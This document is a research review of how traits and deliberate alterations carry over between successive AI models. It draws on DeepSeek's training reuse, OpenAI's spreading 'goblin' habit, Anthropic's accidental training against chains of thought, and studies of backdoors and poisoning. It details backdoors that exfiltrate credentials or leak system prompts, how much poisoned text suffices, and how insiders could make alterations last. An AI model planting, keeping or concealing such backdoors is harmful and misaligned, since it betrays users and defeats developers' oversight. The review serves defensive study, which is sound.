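Olmo's mixture is a collection of smaller datasets. One of them is WildGuardMix, whose makers intended it for training a tool that detects harmful requests. In one run, the Google DeepMind team replaced Olmo's answers only on the WildGuardMix prompts that Olmo or Gemini had refused, less than 1% of the mixture. One organisation had thus used text written for a safety tool to train an assistant, and another had used it in a research experiment. The team's account gives no reason to think that Google trains its released models on Olmo's data.

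The experiment also reused data in a way that would complicate any search for poisoning. The team kept Olmo's prompts but replaced the answers with ones generated by Gemini 3.1 Pro in some runs and by other developers' models in others. This would have removed any corruption in the original answers, but not corruption introduced through the choice of prompts. An investigator who found only "prompts from Olmo 3" in the records would not know which answers the model was trained on.

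The Google DeepMind team reused the same prompts in every run so that any difference between two trained models had to come from the answers. Teams that want to measure an improvement in their methods have a similar reason to keep the data fixed, and may keep using a familiar data mixture after better ones exist.

Developers also reuse tasks because doing so takes almost no extra work. DeepSeek writes that constructing good training tasks for agents has traditionally taken a lot of manual work. Developers also learn which existing tasks they can trust. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek monitored each reinforcement learning task throughout its lifetime, and checked the model's attempts for new signs of faults in the task whenever a new run used it.

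These repeated checks help defenders somewhat, because a reused task gets more scrutiny than one used in a single run. But the checks are designed to find tasks that are broken, too easy, or open to cheating. A task that works correctly and also encourages a habit the insider wants could pass every time, and its good record would then be a reason to keep it.

DeepSeek changed how it uses human judgements with V4. Developers usually collect many human ratings and train a separate model to predict them, then use that model to score answers during reinforcement learning. For tasks without a simple automatic check, DeepSeek had V4 score the answers itself against written criteria, and trained it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this needed only a small set of human annotations. A contractor who deliberately chooses the worse answer would have fewer opportunities to do so, although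 each remaining annotation would count for more. The developer would also depend more on the model that does the judging.

### Text, ratings and tasks from earlier models

Developers sometimes train on another model's output without meaning to. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3-Base might have learned from those models indirectly. Anything V3-Base learned this way was in the starting weights of R1, V3.1 and V3.2.

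By the time of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek was filtering out of its pretraining data any model-written text that it judged to add little, including the output of less capable models and poor machine translations. It objected that such text mostly repeats information already in the corpus and may do harm over a long training run. Fluent answers from a strong model would therefore be more likely to pass the filter. DeepSeek also writes that it is exploring ways to have models improve its data, to prepare for using synthetic data on a large scale.

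Developers already commonly use model-written text in post-training on purpose. For example, the fine-tuning data for R1 included reasoning written by R1-Zero. Vo and colleagues point to another arrangement, in which developers fine-tune a base model on text from an earlier assistant built from the same base model. The new assistant starts from weights that never went through the earlier one's post-training, but it still learns from the earlier one's answers.

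DeepSeek built the final version of V4 mainly through distillation. It trained more than ten specialist models, starting from the V4 base model each time, with separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding. It then combined their skills in one student by on-policy distillation, a form of distillation in which the student writes the text. At each step of the student's answer, the teacher for that subject assigns a probability to every token that could come next, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000. Training moves the student's own probabilities towards the teacher's. DeepSeek gives the quantity that training reduces as

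L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

Here π_θ is the student with weights θ, π_Eᵢ is specialist i, and wᵢ is how much influence DeepSeek gives that specialist over the student. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's, and is zero when they match.

If an insider had altered one specialist, the formula suggests that most of its influence on the student would have come on the kind of question assigned to it. On those questions the student would have learned from the specialist's probabilities for everything it might have written, which contain far more information than a finished answer. The student wrote the text used in this training, and DeepSeek computed the teachers' probabilities during training from internal states stored in a temporary buffer. Someone who later searched the saved text for the specialist's influence might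 therefore find very little, and would need a record of which teachers took part.

DeepSeek used more than 40 teacher models in the final stage of V4.1-Flash's post-training. Their designs could differ from one another and from the student's. DeepSeek says the best teacher for a subject may come from a different stage of model development, and that it could change which teachers were active during training. If any teacher was an older model, V4.1-Flash learned from that model's outputs despite having new weights. The experiments in which a liking for owls passed through number sequences began with closely matched models, whereas DeepSeek's teachers did not have to match the student closely.

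Models also wrote many of the tasks on which V4.1-Flash trained. DeepSeek rewarded the model for writing difficult, error-free problems, and used several agents to turn software projects into exercises. One agent checked that a project would run and planned the exercise. Another set up the files and tests and removed any traces of the solution. Other agents then attempted the exercise, an inspector reviewed their attempts, and a repair agent fixed the problems the inspector found. If the same altered model had filled several of these roles, the inspector might have missed the same flaws as the author.

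DeepSeek built some of these exercises from records of people using its newest model. It encouraged employees and outside partners to use the model in their daily work and, if they wished, to send back records of their sessions. Engineers rebuilt the tools and situations in those records, especially where the model had done badly, and used them for reinforcement learning.

This is the closest documented match to the way a prompt edit might enter later weights. A secret change to the system prompt while employees were using the model would have influenced their sessions, but it would probably have affected the next model only slightly, because the records mostly supplied problems and the model in training had to find its own answers. If employees had reported the odd behaviour as a failure, DeepSeek might have trained the next model to avoid it.

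Part of the system prompt enters training more directly. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek began the prompt with a line giving the desired amount of reasoning as a number from 1 to 100, and rewarded shorter reasoning when the number was low. The public API offers three settings, which correspond to 50, 75 and 100. The model's response to that line is now in its weights, so a change to how DeepSeek used the line in training would have outlasted any correction to the prompt.

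Models from other developers can also determine which data a new model is trained on. DeepSeek used SmolVLM, a small open model, to score the quality of documents containing both text and images, and kept those that scored well to train V4.1-Flash. SmolVLM generated none of the training text, but an alteration that changed its scores could have changed which documents were kept.

### What the documents leave out

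Even an open developer can be vague about model-written data. In the V3.2 model card, DeepSeek says that its research team produces the question-and-answer pairs for post-training, by hand or automatically, and that a small portion are potentially based on user input. "Automatically" might mean that a script reformatted existing questions or that a model wrote most of the answers. The technical reports are much more specific, but a person investigating V3.2 after an incident would need to know which models were involved, when they ran and which files they produced.

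Companies that keep their main models closed have disclosed much less about what they reuse. In the Google DeepMind experiments, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shows that such training is possible inside Google. The team noted that these answers might differ substantially from those in Gemini's original fine-tuning data, so the experiments are weak evidence about how Google made the released model. After users noticed an odd habit of speech in its models, OpenAI described one case in which it had reused rewarded outputs.

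DeepSeek's models have to serve as a proxy for those of the closed companies, and the comparison could mislead in either direction. A company with more computing power might pretrain new models more often, which would shorten the life of an alteration in the weights. It might also build more products on each base model and generate more of its training data with its own models, which would let the alteration spread further.

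| Carrier | Documented example | What the next model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | V3-Base to R1, V3.1 and V3.2 | Old weights |
| Another company's checkpoint | Kimi K2.5 to Cursor's Composer 2; V4-Pro to SLAI T-Rex | Old weights |
| Merged checkpoints | Successive reinforcement learning runs for V4.1-Flash | Old weights, from the same development cycle |
| Pretraining corpus | V3's corpus as the basis of V4's | Old data |
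| Fine-tuning examples | Non-reasoning data from V3 to R1 | Old data |
| Published prompts | Olmo 3's fine-tuning mixture to experiments with Gemini 3 Flash | Old data, sometimes with new answers |
| Web text | Answers by OpenAI's models in V3-Base's web pages | Old outputs, unintentionally |
| Answers written for training | R1-Zero's reasoning to R1 | Old outputs |
| Teachers' probabilities | More than 40 teachers to V4.1-Flash | Old outputs, as probabilities and not as text |
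| Records of use | Sessions with DeepSeek's latest model to V4.1-Flash | Old outputs, turned into new tasks |

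## Case report: a habit that spread across several OpenAI models

DeepSeek's reports show which weights, datasets and outputs the company carried into its next model, but they don't follow any single behaviour. In an account of 29 April 2026, OpenAI followed one through several of its own models, which had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward, then found the same words in the training data of a later model. This is the best-documented public case of an unintended trait appearing in successive releases, though OpenAI established some of the steps much more firmly than others.

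### From a few goblins to a cause

GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. While OpenAI was investigating the model's verbal tics, a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for them too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, and the company did not return to the question for a few months.

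It did so after launching GPT-5.4 in March 2026. By then some users were complaining that "goblin" came up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. OpenAI found that the words clustered in answers to people who had chosen ChatGPT's "nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly.

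The prompt explained some of the mentions of creatures, but not why they became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that the cause was the training that teaches its models to follow a personality setting. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning attempts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with attempts at the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to attempts that contained either word.

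OpenAI did not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. At least 21 datasets are needed to get 76.2%, with 16 of them leaning towards creatures. If each dataset had been equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more of the 21 would lean towards creatures about 1.3% of the time, and a result of 76.2% would be rarer with more datasets. The pattern was therefore probably real, but it is harder to tell whether it was strong enough to explain everything that followed.

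OpenAI applied this reward only when the nerdy prompt was in place, yet a third of all mentions of "goblin" came from other conversations. To find out why, the company tracked the words during training in samples with and without the nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, but the absolute increases could still have differed greatly. If the nerdy samples had gone from 10 mentions per thousand answers to 20, for example, samples with a rate 78 times lower would have gone from about 0.13 to 0.26.

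OpenAI explains the further growth as a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to mention a creature, so the model mentions creatures more often. Engineers then use some of its answers for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention them. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that the model overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

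### GPT-5.5 and the stopgap

OpenAI retired the nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

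Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. In response, OpenAI added a line to the developer prompt, the standing instructions that Codex gives the model. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the line forbids the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other animal or creature unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI se mobiliza para conter interesse espontâneo do ChatGPT por goblins* (2026) reported that the line appears four times in Codex's source code, and that an OpenAI engineer, replying publicly to users, apologised and wrote that he thought the company had already fixed the problem.

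The added line is a deployment change that suppresses a trait in the weights without removing it. OpenAI published a command that Codex users can run to delete the line and let the model mention creatures again. The line also has no effect in other software that calls the same model without it. Users first noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning creatures when they ran it through OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to autonomous agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem*.

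Arena.ai, a website that evaluates models, independently found that GPT-5.5 used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" more often, especially outside its high-thinking mode, as Exame reported. A tester who used only the high-thinking mode would have underestimated the habit. Other people inferred the habit from the instruction. Engadget quoted a post by Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, from the day before OpenAI published its explanation. He noted that system prompts are usually as short as possible and assumed that without the instruction the model would mention goblins a lot.

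### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

| Step | What OpenAI reported | Measured or inferred | Route into the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nerdy reward gave creature words higher scores | Higher scores in 76.2% of audited datasets | Measured | None; this is the likely source of the habit |
| The habit spread to answers without the nerdy prompt | Nearly equal relative rises with and without the prompt | Rise measured, cause inferred | None; the spread happened within one model |
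| Fine-tuning data strengthened the habit in GPT-5.5 | Many examples containing the words | Presence measured, effect inferred | Inheritance, if an earlier model wrote the examples |
| GPT-5.5 began training before the fixes | The order of events | Stated as fact; its effect inferred | Re-exposure, if the run used the old data or the old reward |
| GPT-5.5 started from an earlier model's weights | Nothing | Unknown | Survival, if it did |

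OpenAI's case that the habit spread beyond the nerdy setting depends on mentions of creatures having risen together inside and outside it. Both rates would have risen if the model had generalised from the setting in which it earned the reward, but something else might also have raised them, such as another reward that favoured whimsical language. Training the same model without the nerdy reward and counting its mentions of creatures would test this directly. OpenAI reports no such run, and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

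The link between the reward and GPT-5.1 is also an inference. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins in GPT-5.1's answers in November, but it audited the reward after GPT-5.4 came out and doesn't say which model's training it audited. The reward may well have affected GPT-5.1 in the same way, but the 76.2% figure doesn't show this.

OpenAI gives no estimate of how much the fine-tuning data contributed. *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, a blog post by andreeabogdanovici, lists this among several omissions. OpenAI also left out absolute rates and confidence intervals, and did not separate the effects of the prompt, the reward, the fine-tuning data and users who imitated the model. Without absolute rates, a 175% rise could mean that a word went from extremely rare to very rare.

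The lack of a clear baseline has already caused some confusion. Kerns (2026), in *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while*, wrote that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose nearly 40-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but OpenAI's figure, a rise of 3,881%, was for the nerdy personality only. The rise for ChatGPT as a whole depends on how ordinary answers changed. Suppose that the two-thirds share describes GPT-5.4 and that the nerdy personality was equally popular under both models. Total mentions would then have risen just under threefold if ordinary answers had not changed, and about 40-fold if mentions in ordinary answers had risen in the same proportion as those in nerdy ones. An OpenAI chart caption, which The Indian Express reproduced, describes the increase as "especially for the Nerdy personality", so the overall rise was probably between these two figures.

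### How the habit could have reached GPT-5.5

The table's last column gives conditions because OpenAI did not publish enough to choose among the routes. Inheritance fits the feedback loop best. If GPT-5.4 or an earlier model wrote the examples with goblins in them, GPT-5.5 learned the habit from its predecessor's outputs. But OpenAI did not say which model wrote them. They could have come from an early stage of GPT-5.5's own development, in which case the model was reinforcing a habit it already had.

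If OpenAI had fine-tuned both models on the same examples, each would have picked up the habit separately, which is re-exposure. Reusing the reward would have had a similar effect without shared data, because it would have pushed each new model towards creatures during its own training.

For the habit to have survived into GPT-5.5, that model would have had to start from weights that already had it, as DeepSeek's V3.1 started from V3-Base. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-5.5 did. The answer affects how well the fixes would work, because ending the reward and filtering the data would not remove a habit already in the weights a new model starts from.

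The habit may also have spread by more than one of these routes. The case is good evidence that a trait can persist across releases of a commercial developer's models, but much weaker evidence about which material carried it.

### Whether later models still had it

OpenAI's account stops at GPT-5.5, and there seems to be no public count of creature words for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. The closest substitute is *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reviews language habits in eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026. It lists complaints about GPT-6 Astra's dense wording, repeated explanations and lingering "AI smell", but doesn't mention goblins for that model or for GPT-6.1 Sol.

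This is a weak sign that the fixes worked. The review covers 28 public posts and personal reviews across all eight developers, and Wu and colleagues chose them for relevance, not at random. They warn that comparable measurements of the newest models are sparse. A line in a system prompt could also be suppressing mentions of creatures that the weights would otherwise produce, as happened with GPT-5.5 in Codex.

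Wu and colleagues propose measuring such habits by calculating both the share of responses in which a pattern occurs and the share in which it occurs and a human judge considers it unwarranted. A frog in an answer about amphibians would count only towards the first. GPT-5.5 was still available through the API in November 2026, so an outsider could use this method by sending the same requests to it and its successors, without any instruction about creatures, and comparing the results.

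### Other accidental traits and errors

A phrase can also persist because many developers train on the same public text. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is the name of a laboratory technique that doesn't exist. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology found that GPT-3 and later OpenAI models produced the phrase but older ones did not, according to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real — it's not*. After examining GPT-3's training data, they concluded that the phrase had probably come from Common Crawl, a free collection of text from billions of websites.

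Many companies train on Common Crawl, which could explain why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced the phrase. That would be re-exposure between two companies that, as far as anyone knows, shared no weights. Inheritance is also possible, since later web crawls could include text that GPT-3 wrote. The researchers call such leftovers "digital fossils". All of these models date from before 2025, so the Freethink findings don't settle whether current models still produce the phrase.

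Anthropic's recent models shared a training error. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If the reward function can see this reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less reliable as a check.

Anthropic reported that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The same technical error had gone unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of its training. Redwood Research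 argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process once it noticed that earlier error.

Three models thus trained under the same fault, but that doesn't mean they share a trait. The exposure could have changed how each of them writes its reasoning, or it could have changed very little. The case does add another way for a change to spread, because the training software and its settings can affect each new model even if the developer starts from fresh weights and fresh data. OpenAI's nerdy reward belonged to the same part of the process. An insider who altered how answers are scored might not need to alter weights or plant examples for the change to reach later models.

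### How far the goblins resemble a deliberate change

OpenAI took about four months to get from its first count of goblins to the cause, even though users were complaining, employees were reporting examples and anyone could search for the word. A deliberate alteration would probably be harder to trace. But OpenAI had little reason to hurry over a harmless figure of speech, and had not seen the November numbers as a concern. A company that suspected sabotage would presumably have assigned more people to the problem and stopped the next training run until they found the cause.

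The reward also kept strengthening the creature habit throughout the training in which the reward was active, an advantage that an insider's alteration might lack. Someone who planted a few hundred documents or swapped one checkpoint would have made the change once, and later training might reinforce it, leave it unchanged or wear it away. The goblins are therefore a poor guide to how long a single intervention lasts, but more useful for judging what could happen if someone altered the reward itself and nobody checked it between models.

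The feedback loop works only if the trait appears in the answers that engineers reuse for training. Goblins appeared so often that many examples entered the fine-tuning data, and that frequency also led people to notice them. A backdoor would seldom spread this way, because ordinary training tasks would rarely contain its trigger.

Dispositions are harder to detect than verbal habits. A model that slightly favoured one company's products could show the preference in thousands of reused answers without any single answer looking strange. OpenAI found the faulty reward by sorting answers by whether they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". An investigator looking for a slant would have no such word to sort by and would first need to guess what the slant was about.

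OpenAI's experience also suggests that a behaviour trained in one situation may spread to others. OpenAI rewarded mentions of creatures only under the nerdy prompt, but the model began mentioning them elsewhere. If an insider used rewards to tie a behaviour to one situation, it might spread in the same way, which would give the developer more chances to notice it. But the nerdy prompt was long and asked for a whole personality, and a behaviour tied to a rare string of characters may spread much less.

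## Experiments on the same weights: does later training remove a backdoor?

It is unclear from the public record whether OpenAI's goblin habit survived further training of the same weights. Researchers can test whether a backdoor survives by planting one in a small model and then training the model further on clean data. Results range from nearly complete survival to nearly complete removal, and much of the difference seems to come from what they planted and how they trained the model afterwards.

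### Safety training and poisoned pretraining in 2024

The best-known early result comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for instance by writing code with security flaws, and then gave the models safety training. Many of the backdoors remained. According to a summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), they could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. According to Souly and colleagues, larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors.

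Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, questioned how realistic the *Sleeper Agents* setup was. Hubinger's team had planted its backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, and a real attacker might not have access at that point. This is a good objection for an outsider who can only plant text on the web. But an insider who swaps a checkpoint between pretraining and safety training would have that access, so *Sleeper Agents* is a better model of a checkpoint swap than of poisoned web data.

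Zhang and colleagues tested poisoned web data by pretraining models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of public text, 0.1% of which came from planted documents. They then turned each model into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning and preference training on public datasets meant to make models helpful and safe.

The researchers tested four alterations, each in its own set of models. Three were backdoors, which made the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The gibberish backdoor survived post-training best. Some models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger they looked the same as clean models. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived. In models with more than 1 billion weights, it extracted more of the prompt than a known handwritten trick did from clean models.

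The third backdoor failed. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were not measurably more likely than clean ones to help with harmful requests. They did often produce repetitive nonsense, so post-training had removed the intended behaviour but not every effect of the trigger.

The fourth alteration had no trigger, so it is the closest of these experiments to a disposition. The planted documents always favoured one side of a comparison, for example by preferring one brand of printer to another or by making a false claim about which of two places is larger. On questions held back from training, the finished models leaned towards the planted side more often than clean models did. The team measured this by comparing the probabilities each model gave to two prewritten answers, and a lean in the probabilities might not always show up in conversation. Still, the result suggests that a simple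 bias planted in pretraining can survive the later training that turns a model into a product.

Zhang and colleagues called an alteration persistent if the finished model differed measurably from a clean one. They could not measure most of the attacks before post-training, because a base model can't yet hold a conversation. Their results therefore show how much of an alteration remained but give little indication of how much post-training had removed. An attack that had fallen from 100% to 30% would still have counted as persistent.

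They also used the gibberish backdoor to look for the smallest amount of planted text that would have a lasting effect. The backdoor still worked after post-training when planted text made up 0.001% of the training data, or about a million tokens out of 100 billion. A tenth of that amount had no clear effect.

### What more clean pretraining does

The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used a year later came to about 420,000 tokens, less than half that million. They pretrained 72 models, varying the number of planted documents, the size of the model and the amount of clean text. They found that 100 documents were not enough to implant the gibberish backdoor, but 250 were, even in the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

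This experiment hardly tested whether clean training after the poisoning weakens a backdoor. The planted documents were spread at random through the whole run. With 250 of them, the last one arrives on average when only about 0.4% of the training remains, so the model had almost no time to forget. The result does show that mixing clean text in with the poison does not stop a model from learning a backdoor.

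These models also had no post-training. Souly and colleagues write that they have not assessed whether their backdoors would persist through realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on the question inconclusive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) nonetheless credits both their study and the one by Zhang and colleagues with showing that poison survives supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

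They tested erosion with the language-switching backdoor, which faded slowly under clean pretraining. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after processing one batch of text). An early measurement of the decline would therefore have ranked the two wrongly.

The shortest of these clean runs lasted about 1,700 steps, or about 2.4% of the roughly 71,000 batches the model had already processed. Afterward, the backdoor was weaker but still present. DeepSeek extended V3's pretraining by a little under 6% to make V3.1's base model, so the two cases are closer in proportion than their difference in size would suggest. Souly and colleagues concluded that continued clean training may eventually remove backdoors in certain settings.

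### Retraining on another task

Many developers fine-tune a finished model for one job. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than any word in it. They fine-tuned a model on programming exercises so that it would reveal its system prompt once the input passed a certain length. When the input was a few tokens over that length, the model revealed the full prompt in every test.

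The team then fine-tuned the same model to sort news articles by topic. Afterwards it still revealed its system prompt in about 40% of tests. It sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had started out clean, so a developer who checked only the new task would not have noticed the backdoor.

The retraining was probably brief, since the team's usual settings for this task were three passes through 3,000 clean articles. The team did not name the model used for this test, but the clean model's score is identical to the one they report elsewhere for Gemma-3-4B, which has 4 billion weights.

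The use of a length trigger could also have helped the clean training remove the backdoor. Most other triggers, such as rare strings of characters, seldom appear in ordinary training data, but long inputs are common. Any news article above the threshold would have shown the model a triggered input with a normal answer, which contradicts the backdoor. In a related test, Wen and colleagues mixed such contradictory examples into the data while they were planting the backdoor. With 20 of them, three variants of the trigger worked 97% to 98% of the time. With 100, the rates fell to between 78% and 95%.

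In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how well standard backdoors survive when a user keeps fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 model. Representative methods lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds. In one example, the team planted a backdoor in a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, then fine-tuned it on clean examples of the same task. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70%.

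Cui and colleagues used these figures as the baseline for a more durable attack of their own, so they had some reason to choose weak comparisons. But the losses are not unusual compared with those in other studies. The team also argues that training methods meant to stop a model from forgetting old skills, such as mixing in old examples, tend to preserve its backdoors too.

### Software agents: fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning

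Zhan and colleagues made the most detailed stage-by-stage measurements, using software agents, which are models that fix bugs in code. In their scenario, a supplier releases altered weights and a developer then trains them for its own product, much as Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. The alteration would go through the same kind of later training if an insider had swapped the developer's own starting checkpoint.

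The team planted a backdoor in three open models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Whenever a certain comment appeared in code or a task description, the model would issue a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside address. Planting the backdoor took 1,000 training steps on matched examples with and without the comment.

The researchers then trained each model further, as an unsuspecting developer might. They first ran 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 clean records of successful bug fixes, which is nearly five passes through the data. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other programming tasks, with full reward for fixing a bug and partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one.

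To measure attack success, they took 100 unfinished work sessions, inserted the trigger, let the model continue each one once, and counted how often it issued the exact command. In the main test, the trigger could appear anywhere in the session. In a second test, it appeared at the first opportunity, when the session had little history.

| Model size | After planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Early trigger, after supervised fine-tuning | Early trigger, after reinforcement learning |
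|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Nearly all the damage to the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning. Each percentage point in the table is one session, and reinforcement learning changed the main result by at most one session in either direction. A count of 7 in 100 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%, so the results for the smallest and largest models are indistinguishable. The rise from 6% to 12% in the last row could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues write that it is unresolved whether such increases would recur.

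The backdoor never activated in the reinforcement learning sessions that lacked the trigger. A developer watching the agent work would have seen no sign of it unless the trigger comment happened to appear.

The table is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning leaves backdoors in place, because the reinforcement learning here was light. It had a twentieth as many steps as the fine-tuning, and its learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, started a hundred times lower. It also barely changed the agents' ordinary skills, so it may have had little chance to change their backdoors. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 9.0% for the middle model, did not change for the smallest, and fell slightly for the largest.

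There is some evidence on the other side. Zhan and colleagues report that in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning improved agents at their normal tasks but left attack success essentially unchanged. They also note that one configuration in *Sleeper Agents* produced slightly more flawed code on triggered inputs after reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues suggested random noise and a general gain in ability as possible explanations.

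After supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor worked much more often when the datasets for planting, testing and later training partly overlapped. In an earlier version of the experiment, which had this overlap, it worked 40% of the time in the middle model and 49% in the smallest. In the main experiment, where no programming task appeared in more than one dataset, the rates were 20% and 8% after the same amount of fine-tuning. The only large increase during reinforcement learning was also in the earlier version, from 51% to 70% in the middle model when the trigger came early. That rise is harder to attribute to chance, although it was the largest of several changes the team looked at.

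The largest model solved 101 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite problems before the backdoor was planted and only 20 afterwards. Anyone who compared the two scores would have known that something was wrong, so this alteration was hardly covert. Planting the backdoor evidently disrupted much else in the weights, and later training might have removed a less damaging backdoor at a different rate.

The results above are for a backdoor that nobody designed to last. An attacker who prepares for later training can preserve much more of it. In the middle model, Zhan and colleagues measured 74% after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 20% for the ordinary backdoor.

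### More training, and different training

Continuing the clean fine-tuning removed little more of the backdoor. After 3,000 steps had left attack success at 20% in the middle model, Zhan and colleagues trained it for another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 records, which lowered attack success only to 17%. A further 800 steps left it at 16%.

They then took a copy saved near the end of the first extension and trained it on 4,871 records the model had never seen. After 3,100 steps, attack success was 2%. The most obvious explanation is that the model had little left to learn from the old records, while the new ones still changed its weights. But the new records came from failed attempts to fix bugs and the old ones from successful attempts, and the new run was longer than the continuation it branched from, so the team doesn't claim that novelty alone made the difference. It also doesn't claim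 that the model was still good at its job afterwards.

Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in agents built on a model with 8 billion weights. The backdoors made the agents do things like delete files or transfer money, and they worked almost every time. They then took the role of a defender who doesn't know the trigger, and trained the agents further to add a second backdoor with a trigger the researchers chose.

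In about 56% of 115 experiments, learning a second backdoor erased the first. In the others, the old trigger worked as before, worked only part of the time, or set off the second backdoor's action.

The team next trained the agents to respond normally to the second trigger, which it knew. In 35 of 40 results, this brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5%, even though the training never included the original trigger. When the researchers examined one agent's internal activity afterwards, they still found traces of the old trigger in the intermediate layers. So even when the attack success rate is zero and the behaviour has stopped, the weights may still hold some of what the attacker put there.

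### Why the results disagree

The table puts the experiments side by side. For Hubinger and colleagues it gives the general finding, as later researchers describe it.

| Study | Model size (weights) | Hidden behaviour | Stage of planting | Later training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Several sizes | Flawed code, among others | Fine-tuning | Safety training | Backdoor established | Often remained, more so in larger models |
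| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | Gibberish | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning and preference training | No figure | Up to 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | Help with harmful requests | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning and preference training | No figure | No measurable effect |
| Souly and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Switch to German | Midway through pretraining | At least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining | About 100% | Slow decline |
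| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families | Attacker's chosen answer | Fine-tuning | Clean examples of the same task | 100% | 70% |
| Wen and colleagues | Probably 4 billion | Reveal the system prompt | Fine-tuning | Sorting news articles | About 100% | About 40% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3, 7 and 30 billion | Send out credentials | Fine-tuning | 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, then 150 of reinforcement learning | 100% | 7%, 20% and 8% |
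| Zhan and colleagues | 7 billion | Send out credentials | Fine-tuning | About 6,000 more steps of supervised fine-tuning, half on new data | 20% | 2% |
| Huang and colleagues | 8 billion | Harmful use of tools | Fine-tuning | Planting of a second backdoor | About 100% | Erased in about 56% of experiments |

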